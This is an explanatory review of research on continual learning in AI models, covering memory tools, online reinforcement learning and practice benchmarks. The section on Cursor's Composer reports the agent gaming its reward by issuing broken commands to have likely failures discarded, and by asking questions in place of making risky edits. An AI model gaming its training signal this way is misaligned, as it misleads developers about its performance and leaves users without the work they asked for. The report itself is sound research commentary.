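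The student can also pick up habits that it shouldn't. Some students began answers with "Based on the text…" when there was no text. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) analyses a related problem. In the database example, an agent that sees a demonstration using the settings file may start to prefer that method, although its own was just as correct. This moves the student further than the task requires. Of the 1.64 in the table above, 1.47 comes from changing which correct method the agent uses, and only 0.18 from making fewer mistakes (the sum is slightly off because of rounding).

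In *Learning without Overwriting*, Uemura and Suzuki (2026) offer a theory of why self-distillation causes less forgetting. They treat reasoning as a walk through a network of steps. A hint that names only the key steps changes the model's choices at those steps, while fine-tuning on a full solution changes its choices along the whole path, including at routine steps that other tasks rely on. But they assume that related tasks never need different key steps at the same point. Their theory therefore leaves out corrections that overturn an old habit, the kind users are most likely to make.

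### Models that write their own updates

O'Neill and colleagues showed how much the choice of training examples matters. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) train a model to write its own training examples. In the inner loop of their system, SEAL, the model reads a passage, writes a list of things that follow from it (a "self-edit") and trains on the list with LoRA. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that most improved the updated model's answers to questions about the passage.

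They tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions about Wikipedia passages it could no longer see:

| Training material | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's untrained self-edits | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0% |

In another test, a 1-billion-parameter model chose its own data and training settings for visual puzzles. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of these self-edits from 20% to 72.5%. But the test used only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had selected because a model of this size could solve them with the right training.

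Scoring one self-edit in SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the system has to train and test a separate copy of the model. A round with 50 passages and five self-edits for each takes two to three hours if the copies run one at a time. The training also requires a set of questions with known answers for each passage, and a user's correction doesn't come with one. SEAL still causes some forgetting, since the model's accuracy on earlier passages fell as it took in new ones in sequence.

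Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, try to fix the forgetting by letting the model choose where to write. For each passage the model lists up to ten of its 28 layers, and LoRA updates only those. The reward during training includes the damage to earlier passages:

reward = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average drop in accuracy on earlier passages.

After 100 passages, their model correctly answered 20.46% of questions about the earlier ones, compared with 14.64% without the forgetting term and 1.30% for SEAL. Always updating the last ten layers gave nearly the same result, 20.10%, but the model was worse at learning new passages, with 28.78% correct just after each update instead of 35.40%.

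The comparison with SEAL makes this result look better than it is. Before any training, the same model correctly answered 28.17% of the questions about the passages, which is more than it answered after 100 updates.

Wang and colleagues also had the model take in long documents in pieces and then answer a question without seeing the text. On the shorter documents it scored 42.3%, against 38.0% for the original model with the whole document in view. On the longer ones, the scores were 37.0% and 35.5%. There were only 40 shorter and 20 longer documents, so these differences could be due to chance. Each round of training on 50 Wikipedia passages took about 4.3 hours. The model also began to repeat itself. For 100 passages, it produced more than 80 different lists of layers after the second round, but only 33 in one version and 5 in another after the fourth.

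### Eight methods on one model

Most of these methods come from papers that test them on tasks their inventors chose. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, change only the text the model sees. Four change the model's weights: fine-tuning, a variant of SDFT that uses the model from the previous stage as the teacher, and two methods that learn from scored attempts, GRPO and SDPO. The last two are Cartridges, which compresses text into a small trained memory, and In-place TTT, the test-time training method that resets after each input.

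After every stage, the researchers test the model on all the stages, including those still to come. The scores form a "forgetting matrix". Here is one with invented numbers:

| Tested after training on | Tool use | Finance | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Tool use | 60 | 24 | 42 |
| Finance | 54 | 50 | 46 |
| Biology | 50 | 40 | 70 |

Backward transfer is the average change in earlier skills' scores from the end of each skill's own training stage to the end of the whole sequence. Tool use fell from 60 to 50 and finance from 50 to 40, so backward transfer is (−10 − 10)/2 = −10. A negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much earlier stages improved a skill before the model trained on it. Finance had risen from 20 to 24 by the time its stage began, and biology from 40 to 46, so forward transfer is (4 + 6)/2 = +5. A model that only avoids forgetting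 can score zero on both measures, so forward transfer is better evidence that learning accumulates.

The experiments covered four kinds of change:

| What changes | Test | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT, the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three | GEPA, which lost nearly all its gain in finance |
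| Particular facts | Monthly changes to Wikipedia | GRPO, which learned some changes and kept other facts | Cartridges and In-place TTT, which learned almost nothing |
| Slow trends | Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT and Cartridges | GRPO, GEPA and ACE, which got worse on future years |
| The agent's surroundings, through its own actions | Linked tasks in web applications | ACE and fine-tuning, each better than no learning | Both still failed most long sequences |

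No method did best in every case. GRPO learns from whether each answer is right, which works when a fact has clearly changed. But share prices are so noisy that GRPO often reinforced bad reasoning that had led to a correct guess by luck. SDFT keeps the model close to its previous version, which protects it from noise but also hinders it from updating facts that it should change.

Several results in the table are less certain than they look. On the first version of the Wikipedia test, SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell by half, from about 0.30 to 0.15. In a version without edits that only changed formatting, the score didn't drop, but SDFT still didn't learn the new facts. SDFT's best result on share prices, about 62% on future years, rests on as few as 50 reports. The web tasks compared only two of the eight methods, and on different models.

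The learning rates also differed. In the test with three subjects, fine-tuning used a rate one-tenth of SDFT's, because the higher rate ruined the fine-tuned model. Piskorz and colleagues found that the learning rate can matter more than the method, so the different rates may explain part of the gap between fine-tuning and SDFT. All the tests except the web tasks used one 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning switched off, so the ranking could change in larger models. The conflict between keeping old beliefs and revising them will probably remain, because no fixed amount of caution suits both.

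### A new model every five hours

Some companies already retrain their models on data from everyday use, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor can do so several times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes an early version of this process for Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and each cycle of releasing a model and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

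In their simplified example of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model earns the most by making suggestions only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, checks the result for regressions and releases it. In a comparative test with live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer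 dissatisfied replies.

The fast cycle keeps the training on-policy or nearly so, because the model being trained is almost the same one that produced the data. The regression checks can catch forgetting, though Cursor hasn't published measurements of how much occurs over many cycles. It has described two ways that Composer learned to cheat. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor changed the rewards to stop both.

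This is a kind of continual learning, since use changes the model's weights within hours, without anyone writing notes. But the model learns what works for users on average. User feedback is so noisy that each update needs a very large batch, and one developer's correction has almost no effect on it. If thousands of developers make similar complaints, the model may become more careful with live databases in general. It won't learn which database one developer's project uses for tests, and it shouldn't, because every other customer gets the same weights.

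Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations. A large company might generate enough feedback for that, but a single user who corrects the agent once probably never will. For that user, the method would have to learn from one example instead of billions of tokens.

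## Can long context, notes and memory tools replace learning in the weights?

Cursor's method needs more data than one user's correction, but a model can use a one-line correction in its context window. Amodei's view that continual learning may not need solving depends on how much a model can learn this way, and in particular on whether it can improve at a job over months with frozen weights, given enough text or good enough notes.

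### How a frozen model learns from its context

For each token it reads, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, the layer compares that token's query with the key of every token so far and turns the results into shares that add up to 1. It then adds up the values in those proportions:

output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, with aᵢ proportional to exp(q · kᵢ ÷ √d),

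where d is the length of a key. The weights that produce queries, keys and values are fixed, but the keys and values themselves depend on the text. New text therefore changes what the layer computes, much as new weights would.

One theory is that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent, the method used in training to adjust weights. Suppose the context contains two examples of an unknown rule, in which the input (1, 0) gives 2 and (0, 1) gives 3, and the model must predict the output for (1, 1). A simple learner could assume that the output for an input x is w · x, start with w at zero and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error. With a suitable step size, the new w is 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3), which predicts 5.

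An attention layer can get the same answer without ever computing w. If it uses the example inputs as keys, the example outputs as values and the new input as the query, and skips the step that turns scores into shares, it computes

2 × [(1, 0) · (1, 1)] + 3 × [(0, 1) · (1, 1)] = 5.

The two methods agree for any set of examples, because both compute Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x). In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that simplified attention layers trained on problems like this one learn almost exactly this calculation, and that extra layers can act as extra steps.

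The theory is only a loose analogy for real language models. They use the full version of attention, and their answers often change with the order of the examples, while the sum above is the same in any order. But the analogy helps explain Byrnes's objection. The model never stores the learned rule w = (2, 3), so it has to work the rule out again from the examples each time. If each layer acts as one step, a model with 36 layers gets 36 steps per token, while Byrnes thinks real learning needs millions of small changes.

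### What a million tokens cost

While a model works, it keeps the keys and values of everything in its context, because recomputing them for each new token would be far too slow. The memory this takes per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number,

where the 2 covers keys and values. Qwen3-8B, the model used to compare eight training methods, has 36 layers, each with 8 heads that store keys and values. Each head stores 128 numbers, at 2 bytes per number. That comes to 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token, for a piece of text that takes up about 4 bytes on a disk. The larger Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and the same kind of heads.

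| Model | Memory per token | Memory for a million tokens | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 147 kB | 147 GB | 16 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 328 kB | 328 GB | 141 GB |

For Qwen3-8B, the keys and values for a million tokens would take up nine times as much memory as the weights. Neither model can read that many tokens, but at Qwen3-8B's limit of about 131,000, the keys and values take up 19 GB. Each conversation also needs its own keys and values, whereas all users share the weights.

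A rank-16 LoRA addition to every weight matrix in Qwen3-8B's layers takes about 87 MB, as much as the keys and values of roughly 600 tokens. So if developers could train lessons into the weights reliably, keeping them there would take far less memory than having the model reread them in every session.

Newer designs store less per token. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, compresses its keys and values to about 70 kB per token, half of what the far smaller Qwen3-8B stores. This supports Amodei's view that longer windows are an engineering problem. But a longer window eventually fills up, and the model has to find the relevant information in it.

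### What memory tools keep and lose

Memory tools save space in the context window by shortening the text or by keeping it on disk until the model needs it. The shortened version may leave out a correction the model was given on Monday, and if the correction is on disk, the model may fail to retrieve it.

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, automatically summarize a conversation as it grows. If Monday's session was mostly about a login bug, the summary may keep the fix but drop the rule about databases. The rule is then lost unless the software kept the original text.

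Retrieval leaves the notes in a store and fetches a few when they seem relevant. Mem0, for example, extracts short memories at each step and later looks up the ones closest in meaning to the current task. The search may miss the rule about databases if a request on Tuesday to tidy up the login page doesn't resemble it closely enough. Irrelevant notes can also crowd out useful ones, and the right note becomes harder to find as the store grows.

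A notepad avoids the search, because the software puts the whole file into the context every time. The file has to stay short, so the model must select what to add and delete. It might record only that the login tests use the test database, a note too narrow to help with the next bug. A skill file contains instructions for one kind of task, such as running a project's tests, and the agent opens it when that task comes up. This works well for a fixed procedure, but instructions written after one case may not fit the next.

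ACE, short for agentic context engineering, keeps a "playbook" of short, separate lessons. After each task, the model reviews what went right or wrong, and the system adds or edits individual entries. Editing one entry at a time prevents a common failure in which a model rewrites all its notes and reduces them to a few generalities. But the playbook usually omits the data the lessons came from.

Cartridges replace a document in the model's context with a small set of trained keys and values. The model writes many questions and answers about the document, and a training program adjusts the keys and values until the model answers as if the whole document were in view. The model's weights stay the same. The Cartridges paper reports results as good as with the full text, using about 39 times less memory. However, each document needs its own training run, people can't read or edit the result as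 text, and it may lack anything the practice questions didn't cover.

### Continual Learning Bench

These tools are useful only if they help a system do better on later tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six series of related problems. The problems in each series share a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training but can discover as it works through them. Two or three specialists in each field checked that the problems were realistic and that experience should help.

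| Domain | Problems | What a system can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including those that are silent at the moment |
| Software repair | 19 bugs in two projects | Where the main code is and how to run the tests |
| Disease forecasting | 20 datasets | Which traits predict survival, though each study names and codes them differently |
| Database questions | 40 questions | What the obscure table and column names mean, and which prices are in cents |
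| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of each opponent |
| Sales forecasting | 12 years | Growth rates and price effects across three furniture shops |

Each system runs through a series twice, once keeping whatever it has saved and once with everything wiped between problems. The normalised gain is

(average reward with memory − average reward with resets) ÷ (highest possible reward − average reward with resets).

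It is the share of the possible improvement that the system achieved through experience, so a model that already does well without memory gets no credit for its starting ability.

In the database series, for example, an agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers each question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of those queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 per question with memory and 0.205 with resets. Its normalised gain was therefore (0.551 − 0.205) ÷ (1 − 0.205), or 43.6%.

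The simplest system, Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context, had the highest average gain across the six domains, at 25.4%. Sonnet's gain was 23.9% in Claude Code and 18.2% with a notepad. On GPT-5.4, plain context had a gain of 20.1% and cost $18 for a full run. Mem0 did as well as plain context, with 20.2%, but ACE had a gain of only 8.6% and was the most expensive of all the systems, at about $63.

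The averages hide large differences between domains. Applying the formula to the rewards that Asawa and colleagues published for each domain gives these gains, in per cent:

| Domain | Sonnet 4.6, plain context | Sonnet 4.6, notepad | GPT-5.4, plain context | GPT-5.4, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 24 | 23 | 38 | 0 |
| Software repair | 23 | 8 | 7 | 18 |
| Disease forecasting | 7 | 16 | −2 | 13 |
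| Database questions | 25 | 11 | 24 | 7 |
| Poker | 3 | −25 | −4 | 0 |
| Sales forecasting | 71 | 75 | 57 | 13 |
| Average | 25.4 | 18.2 | 20.1 | 8.6 |

More than half of the notepad's shortfall comes from poker. Sonnet 4.6 won about 2.6 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand with resets, which left it no memory, but keeping notes cut that to about 1. Without poker, the notepad would trail plain context by about 3 points instead of 7.

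Compared with plain context, ACE did worst on radio monitoring and sales, where it helps to keep exact frequencies or past sales figures. It did better than plain context on software repair, where a short lesson on running the tests can save many steps. This pattern fits the idea that a playbook loses the underlying data, although six domains are too few to establish it.

Asawa and colleagues also measured gains on the first problem after conditions changed, such as a new poker opponent, separately from gains on later problems under the same conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried the most over to new conditions. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain context carried over almost nothing, so their gains came mostly from repeated exposure to the same conditions. A notepad may therefore have an advantage when conditions keep changing, even though it scored lower overall.

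Snorkel AI, which helped build the test, runs a public leaderboard on its *Continual Learning Bench* page that lists the same twelve systems as the paper. The newest model on it is Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. Some scores differ from the paper's, and Snorkel AI doesn't explain why. On the leaderboard, Claude Code ties with plain context on Sonnet 4.6, at 24.1%, and Mem0 beats plain context on GPT-5.4, by 22.4% to 18.9%. In both the paper and the leaderboard, plain context beats notepads on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and ACE on GPT-5.4, but the notepad beats plain context on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

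The benchmark's short series also favour plain context. Each has at most 120 problems, so most or all of the history can fit in the context window. A system that worked for a year would have to discard or compress some of its history, and the ranking could then change.

CL-bench, a separate test with a similar name, measures how well a model learns from a text that someone else has prepared, but not whether the model improves over a series of its own attempts. According to Epoch AI, it gives the model new material, such as the laws of a fictional country or the rules of an invented game, and checks whether the model can apply it. It has 1,899 tasks, and a model must meet every criterion for a task to solve it.

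### Holding on to wrong beliefs

In Continual Learning Bench, Asawa and colleagues often saw models form a wrong belief early and keep it after feedback showed their answers were wrong. This was more common than simple forgetting, though they don't report how often it happened. The benchmark's database series is designed to provoke this failure. After question 20, the software changes the database. For example, it adds a column of updated prices and leaves the old one in place. An agent that relies on its earlier notes will keep using the old prices.

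Agents also made the opposite mistake and changed their minds too easily. In the sales series, one agent decided that its last forecast for king-size beds in New York had been too high, so it predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. When its next score was slightly lower, it decided that this forecast had been too low and predicted that sales would grow by 16% a year, from 321 to 580. A careful forecaster would have weighed the latest result against the whole history.

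In the disease series, an agent had useful notes but didn't apply them. By the fifteenth dataset, it had seen studies that measured family history, memory tests and a protein. The new dataset lacked these measurements, so the agent had to rely on the earlier studies for 28 of the 36 patient groups it was asked about. It decided that those groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same survival estimates. It scored almost the same as if it had used the overall average for everyone.

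In an August talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), project lead Parth Asawa tentatively suggested that some memory tools may perform poorly because a model becomes confident in its notes and finds them harder to revise. The extra processing can also fill the context with unrelated material. This explanation fits the poker result, in which notes did harm, but nobody has tested it directly.

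### Do summaries beat the raw history?

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) compared skill files with plain context over series of 100 tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7 worked on law, finance and healthcare tasks that generally became harder, with feedback after each one. The average score was 0.469 when the software reset everything between tasks and 0.585 when the agent kept its context and feedback. The average was no higher, at 0.582, when the agent also maintained a library of skills.

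Skill files helped when the answer had to match exactly, while plain context usually did better on open-ended questions. Guan and colleagues think skills make a procedure more consistent but can make the agent rely too much on earlier solutions. They also found that an older model, GPT-4o, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. So a growing skill library can be a sign that a model is recording each case separately instead of working out what the cases have in common.

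*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent winner in household simulations either. Agents first did simple tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, then harder ones that combined the same actions. In Codex, GPT-5.6-Terra solved 52% of the harder tasks with the raw history of two practice tasks in context, and 26% with only its own written summary. The ranking reversed when the same model ran in Hermes, a different software harness, where it solved 16% with the history and 34% with the summary.

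One explanation for such mixed results is that many test series contain little worth remembering. In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary series of tasks with series designed so that later tasks could reuse earlier solutions. Different memory designs performed almost alike on the ordinary series, but differed more clearly on the controlled ones. On the ordinary series, gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse.

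This may apply to Guan and colleagues' comparison, in which they estimate that earlier tasks covered only about 36% of the core skills each later task needed. A good skill library might help more where tasks overlap more, as they probably do for someone who works on one company's software all year.

### Does more experience keep helping?

The agents in these tests mostly improve once and then stop, whereas a person who does a job for six months usually keeps improving. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, one practice task raised the success rate on harder tasks from 8–10% to 28–40%, but further practice, up to six tasks, brought no consistent improvement.

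Practice reduced the share of impossible actions the agents chose, such as trying to use something they couldn't reach, by 13 to 20 percentage points. The agents may have plateaued because one example is enough to teach them which actions the simulator allows, and five more mostly repeat that lesson. If so, the plateau reflects the tasks as much as the agents' ability to learn.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit when agents did machine-learning research. Agents worked through series of three to five related problems, with 30 minutes per problem to build a model, such as one that forecasts electricity use. One copy of the agent kept its session and files between problems, and another started afresh each time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents that kept their work led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point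 scale, but by the deadline their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points.

All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their work, but only Sonnet 4.6 clearly finished with better ones, by 7.6 points. The other four finished between 0.9 points worse and 0.4 points better. Most of these comparisons use a single pair of runs, so the small differences mean little. The large early lead is still useful to anyone who pays for an agent by the hour, but it isn't evidence that the agent has become a better researcher.

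*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has the longest series, with 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. One task, about an outdated chip design, starts with a list of bug fixes and ends with a notice to customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the levels and finished all five in 28 tasks. Across 17 systems, feedback and one more attempt after a failure raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 points.

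None of these figures measures how much the systems gained from learning, because nobody ran the same systems with their memory wiped between tasks. The second attempt also comes straight after the feedback, so it mainly tests whether an agent can fix a mistake it has just been told about. The harness clearly matters. With the same six models and a second attempt allowed, Hermes passed 28.2% of levels on average, compared with 16.8% for another harness, OpenClaw. Better memory may be part of the reason, but the harnesses also differ in other ways.

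The exam also shows how quickly real work exceeds a context window. Opus 5 processed about 381 million tokens in its run with one attempt per level. Much of that was probably the same text read repeatedly, but even a tenth of it would fill a million-token window 38 times. No system could hold that much in context, so every agent needs some form of compaction or notes for work this long.

Across the tests that include a comparison with resets, earlier experience usually helped, and elaborate memory did not reliably do better than keeping the raw history while it still fit in the context window. When researchers varied the amount of practice or the time available, the benefit tended to come early and then level off.

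### Where do the failures come from?

Some failures clearly come from the memory tool. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent repaired programs of several recurring kinds and stored what it learned as skills. With the stored skills held fixed, limiting retrieval to skills from the same kind of task raised the agent's average score from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of runs, retrieval by kind of task beat one shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055. Using the shared memory was therefore slightly worse than never updating the memory, even though the shared memory contained useful skills.

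Better retrieval can't fix everything, because models also fail when the information is already in front of them. The best system in Continual Learning Bench used plain context, so it had nothing to retrieve, yet it achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Bad learning may not explain all of the missing three-quarters, since the highest possible scores may be out of reach for any real system. The agent in the disease series took notes on the earlier studies, then dismissed those notes. A system that ignores its own notes, or keeps swinging between two forecasts, would do badly even with perfect retrieval.

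Qin and colleagues tested notes more directly. They started every task in a fresh session and gave the agent only cards it had written about earlier experiments. The cards included the evidence for each claim and the conditions under which it applied. Some agents received cards from the same series of tasks, and others from an unrelated series. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as the relevant ones. Either the relevant cards contained little useful information or the agents didn't use them well. In one case, very specific cards led Sonnet 4.6 to stay with a weaker type of forecasting model.

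*SCLATE* (2026), a system for running agents and memory tools together over long periods, found that models vary widely in how they use the same harness and memory. This favours the optimists, because post-training can teach a model to use notes well, and its weights would not have to change after release. For example, a developer could reward a model for its performance on the fiftieth task in a series, which would also reward it for writing notes that help it later.

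The case against frozen weights is harder to judge from these benchmarks because none of them tested a system that updates its weights. According to Snorkel AI, Asawa expects weight updates to work best in the long run and favours training models from scratch to be good learners. His results don't yet support that view over the alternatives. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment with twenty facts, the model did much better when the facts were in its prompt than when they were in its weights, so moving lessons into the weights could easily have lowered the benchmark scores.

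The tasks also don't test Byrnes's argument for changing the weights, which is about subjects with many new concepts that build on one another. An obscure column name or a poker opponent's habit is a new fact about a familiar kind of thing. A frozen model could get very good at using such facts and still fail in the way Byrnes describes.

For work that fits in the context window, the best-supported explanation for weak learning is that models use their experience badly, and poor retrieval often makes this worse. For work that lasts months, the cost of storing keys and values and the information lost in compaction become more serious problems, and learning in the weights is cheaper. A fair test would give the same thousand tasks to a frozen model with notes and a model with nightly weight updates, then compare each model's score with its own score after resets.

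## Do newer models learn better from practice?

If scale and better training are closing the gap, newer models should gain more from the same amount of practice than older ones did. The learning gain, which is the part of the score that comes from practice, has to rise. A higher score isn't enough evidence by itself, because a new model may start out better. On one board-game test, the learning gain rose from about zero in July 2026 to between two and five of a possible 21 objectives in October.

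### Thirty games without improvement

The research group Epoch AI wanted a task that models were unlikely to have learned in training but could plausibly improve at. It chose *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The benchmark, EBR-bench, uses the game's first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours and offer up to 21 objectives. A model receives the rules, a card database and a map. It can also keep notes, which it needs because its context fills up and is compacted several times in every game.

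The first results appeared on 1 July 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played up to 30 games in a row and were told that only the last fifth of the games would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives an experienced human player achieves. They scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

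Most of the lost points came from a rule about "fatigue". Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and lasted 15 rounds a day. Random play took 3.5 points per round and lasted about 5 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points per round and lasted fewer than 8 rounds, and neither learned to do better.

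The models also experimented very little. Before each game the player builds a deck, and the best deck can score perhaps twice as much as the worst. The main choices allow 32 types of deck, yet every model used its most-used type in at least half of its practice games. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives, and a more detailed guide later helped more. So the models could use good lessons to some extent, but they weren't finding them on their own.

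### Auditors and human players

Epoch AI hired an independent auditor, Generality Labs, which reviewed the first version of the benchmark at the end of July. The auditor found the game itself very well constructed but thought the setup might be hiding some of the models' ability to learn. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page lists the main suggestions with its replies:

| Auditor's suggestion | Epoch AI's reply |
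|---|---|
| Switch off notes or compaction to see what they contribute | Impractical in games this long, so it compared full runs with runs of only two games |
| Make models reorganise their notes regularly, because contradictions and anecdotes pile up | Declined, because keeping good notes is part of the ability under test |
| Allow many more games | Tried 18 instead of 10, then stopped because the extra games had little effect |
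| Warn models before compaction and time it to fall between games | Declined, because coping with compaction is also part of the test |
| Use the same compaction method for every model | Declined, because customers would use each company's own method |

Epoch AI accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn. This matters a lot for judging what a frozen model can do with the best possible support, but less for comparing generations if the settings suit old and new models equally well. However, they may not. When compaction started at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of the context window, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These effects are about as large as most of the learning gains that Epoch AI later found.

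Epoch AI measures a model's learning gain by comparing two separate runs. In one, the model plays eight practice games and then two scored games. In the other, it plays only two games and has to do its best from the start. The gain is the better score from the first run's scored games minus the better score from the second run. Both scores are the best of two, so the practised model doesn't get extra chances at a lucky score.

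Between mid-July and mid-August, Epoch AI also paid 15 people to learn the game through a text interface similar to the one the models use. Their gaming experience varied, and two dropped out early. The best player achieved all 21 objectives. People can't forget a game and start again, so Epoch AI calculated each person's gain by subtracting their best score in the first two games from their best score in the final two. This could overstate how much people learned, because they knew their early games wouldn't count, though the transcripts suggest that they tried hard anyway.

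### One overpowered card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In its *EBR-bench update* of 7 October, Epoch AI reported that Astra scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single card that lets a player bypass much of the game's fatigue and travel. Earlier models had played the card without making full use of it, but the best human player had used the same approach as Astra.

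On 22 September Epoch AI banned the card. It called the strategy legitimate but wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model can find "one weird trick". One objection to the ban is that finding such a trick is one purpose of practice. But a perfect score based on one discovery is weak evidence of how a model would do in a game that has no such card. It also doesn't show that practice led to the discovery, because a model might have spotted the card's potential by reading the database before its first game.

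Older scores still seem usable after the ban, because several other leading models did about as well without the card as with it. However, the ban complicates the comparison with people. Epoch AI says that since Astra's release, leading models have on average done better than the median human player and have occasionally matched the best one, but the people could use the card, and Astra's published score comes from games without it.

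By October, practice was helping leading models. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models achieved two to three more. At the time of the audit, gains had been either indistinguishable from zero or negative. Epoch AI attributes those earlier results to poor note-taking and says more capable models have since taken better notes.

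Epoch AI and its auditor agree that lessons could plausibly get from one game to the next only through notes and compaction summaries. The gains therefore didn't depend on changing the model's weights between games. This is good evidence for Amodei's view that a model can learn a job from text, and against the idea that the July result shows a permanent limit of frozen models.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The figure of five comes from a single setting, and Epoch AI now usually runs each experiment five times instead of ten. The test also changed on 21 August, when Epoch AI made it clearer in the instructions that the model must discover the 21 objectives for itself, which may encourage useful exploration. Epoch AI dropped the 18-game runs in September after consistently finding that they added little, so the benefit of practice still seems to come early and then level off.

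It is easier to show that models are getting better at playing games than that they are getting better at learning them. Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, reports that within a few months leading models went from barely being able to beat the card game to winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Win rates can rise this way even if no model learns anything while it plays.

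### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over a shorter span. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal from its own moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's scores in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets Astra carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it grows long.

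| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores are 62.7% and 99.9%. They come from different effort levels, but the gap is more than 35 points at every level. The weights are the same in both columns, so differences in scale, post-training or architecture can't explain the gap. Spending can't either, since the Standard runs cost more. Astra could evidently work out the games, but its own notes left out things it needed later.

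In the bottom row, reasoning effort is set to none, so there is presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rises by more than 60 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping more of the ordinary conversation. This would fit the results of Continual Learning Bench, where the raw history often did better than notes. But ARC Prize preserved hidden reasoning and kept more of the conversation at the same time, so the table can't separate their effects.

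The harness effect is so large that someone who tested an old model in the first harness and a new one in the second could mistake the difference for several years of progress. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a related complaint, that rival developers have no access to the Provider Adapter. This is a fair objection to ranking companies by the 99.9% score, but a weaker one to the claim that Astra can learn these games, because the harness relies on features that OpenAI designed for its own model.

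The number of actions Astra needed is better evidence of fast learning than its score. ARC Prize had earlier tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and it used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as its baseline. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models, because even a model that solved a game might have needed far more exploration.

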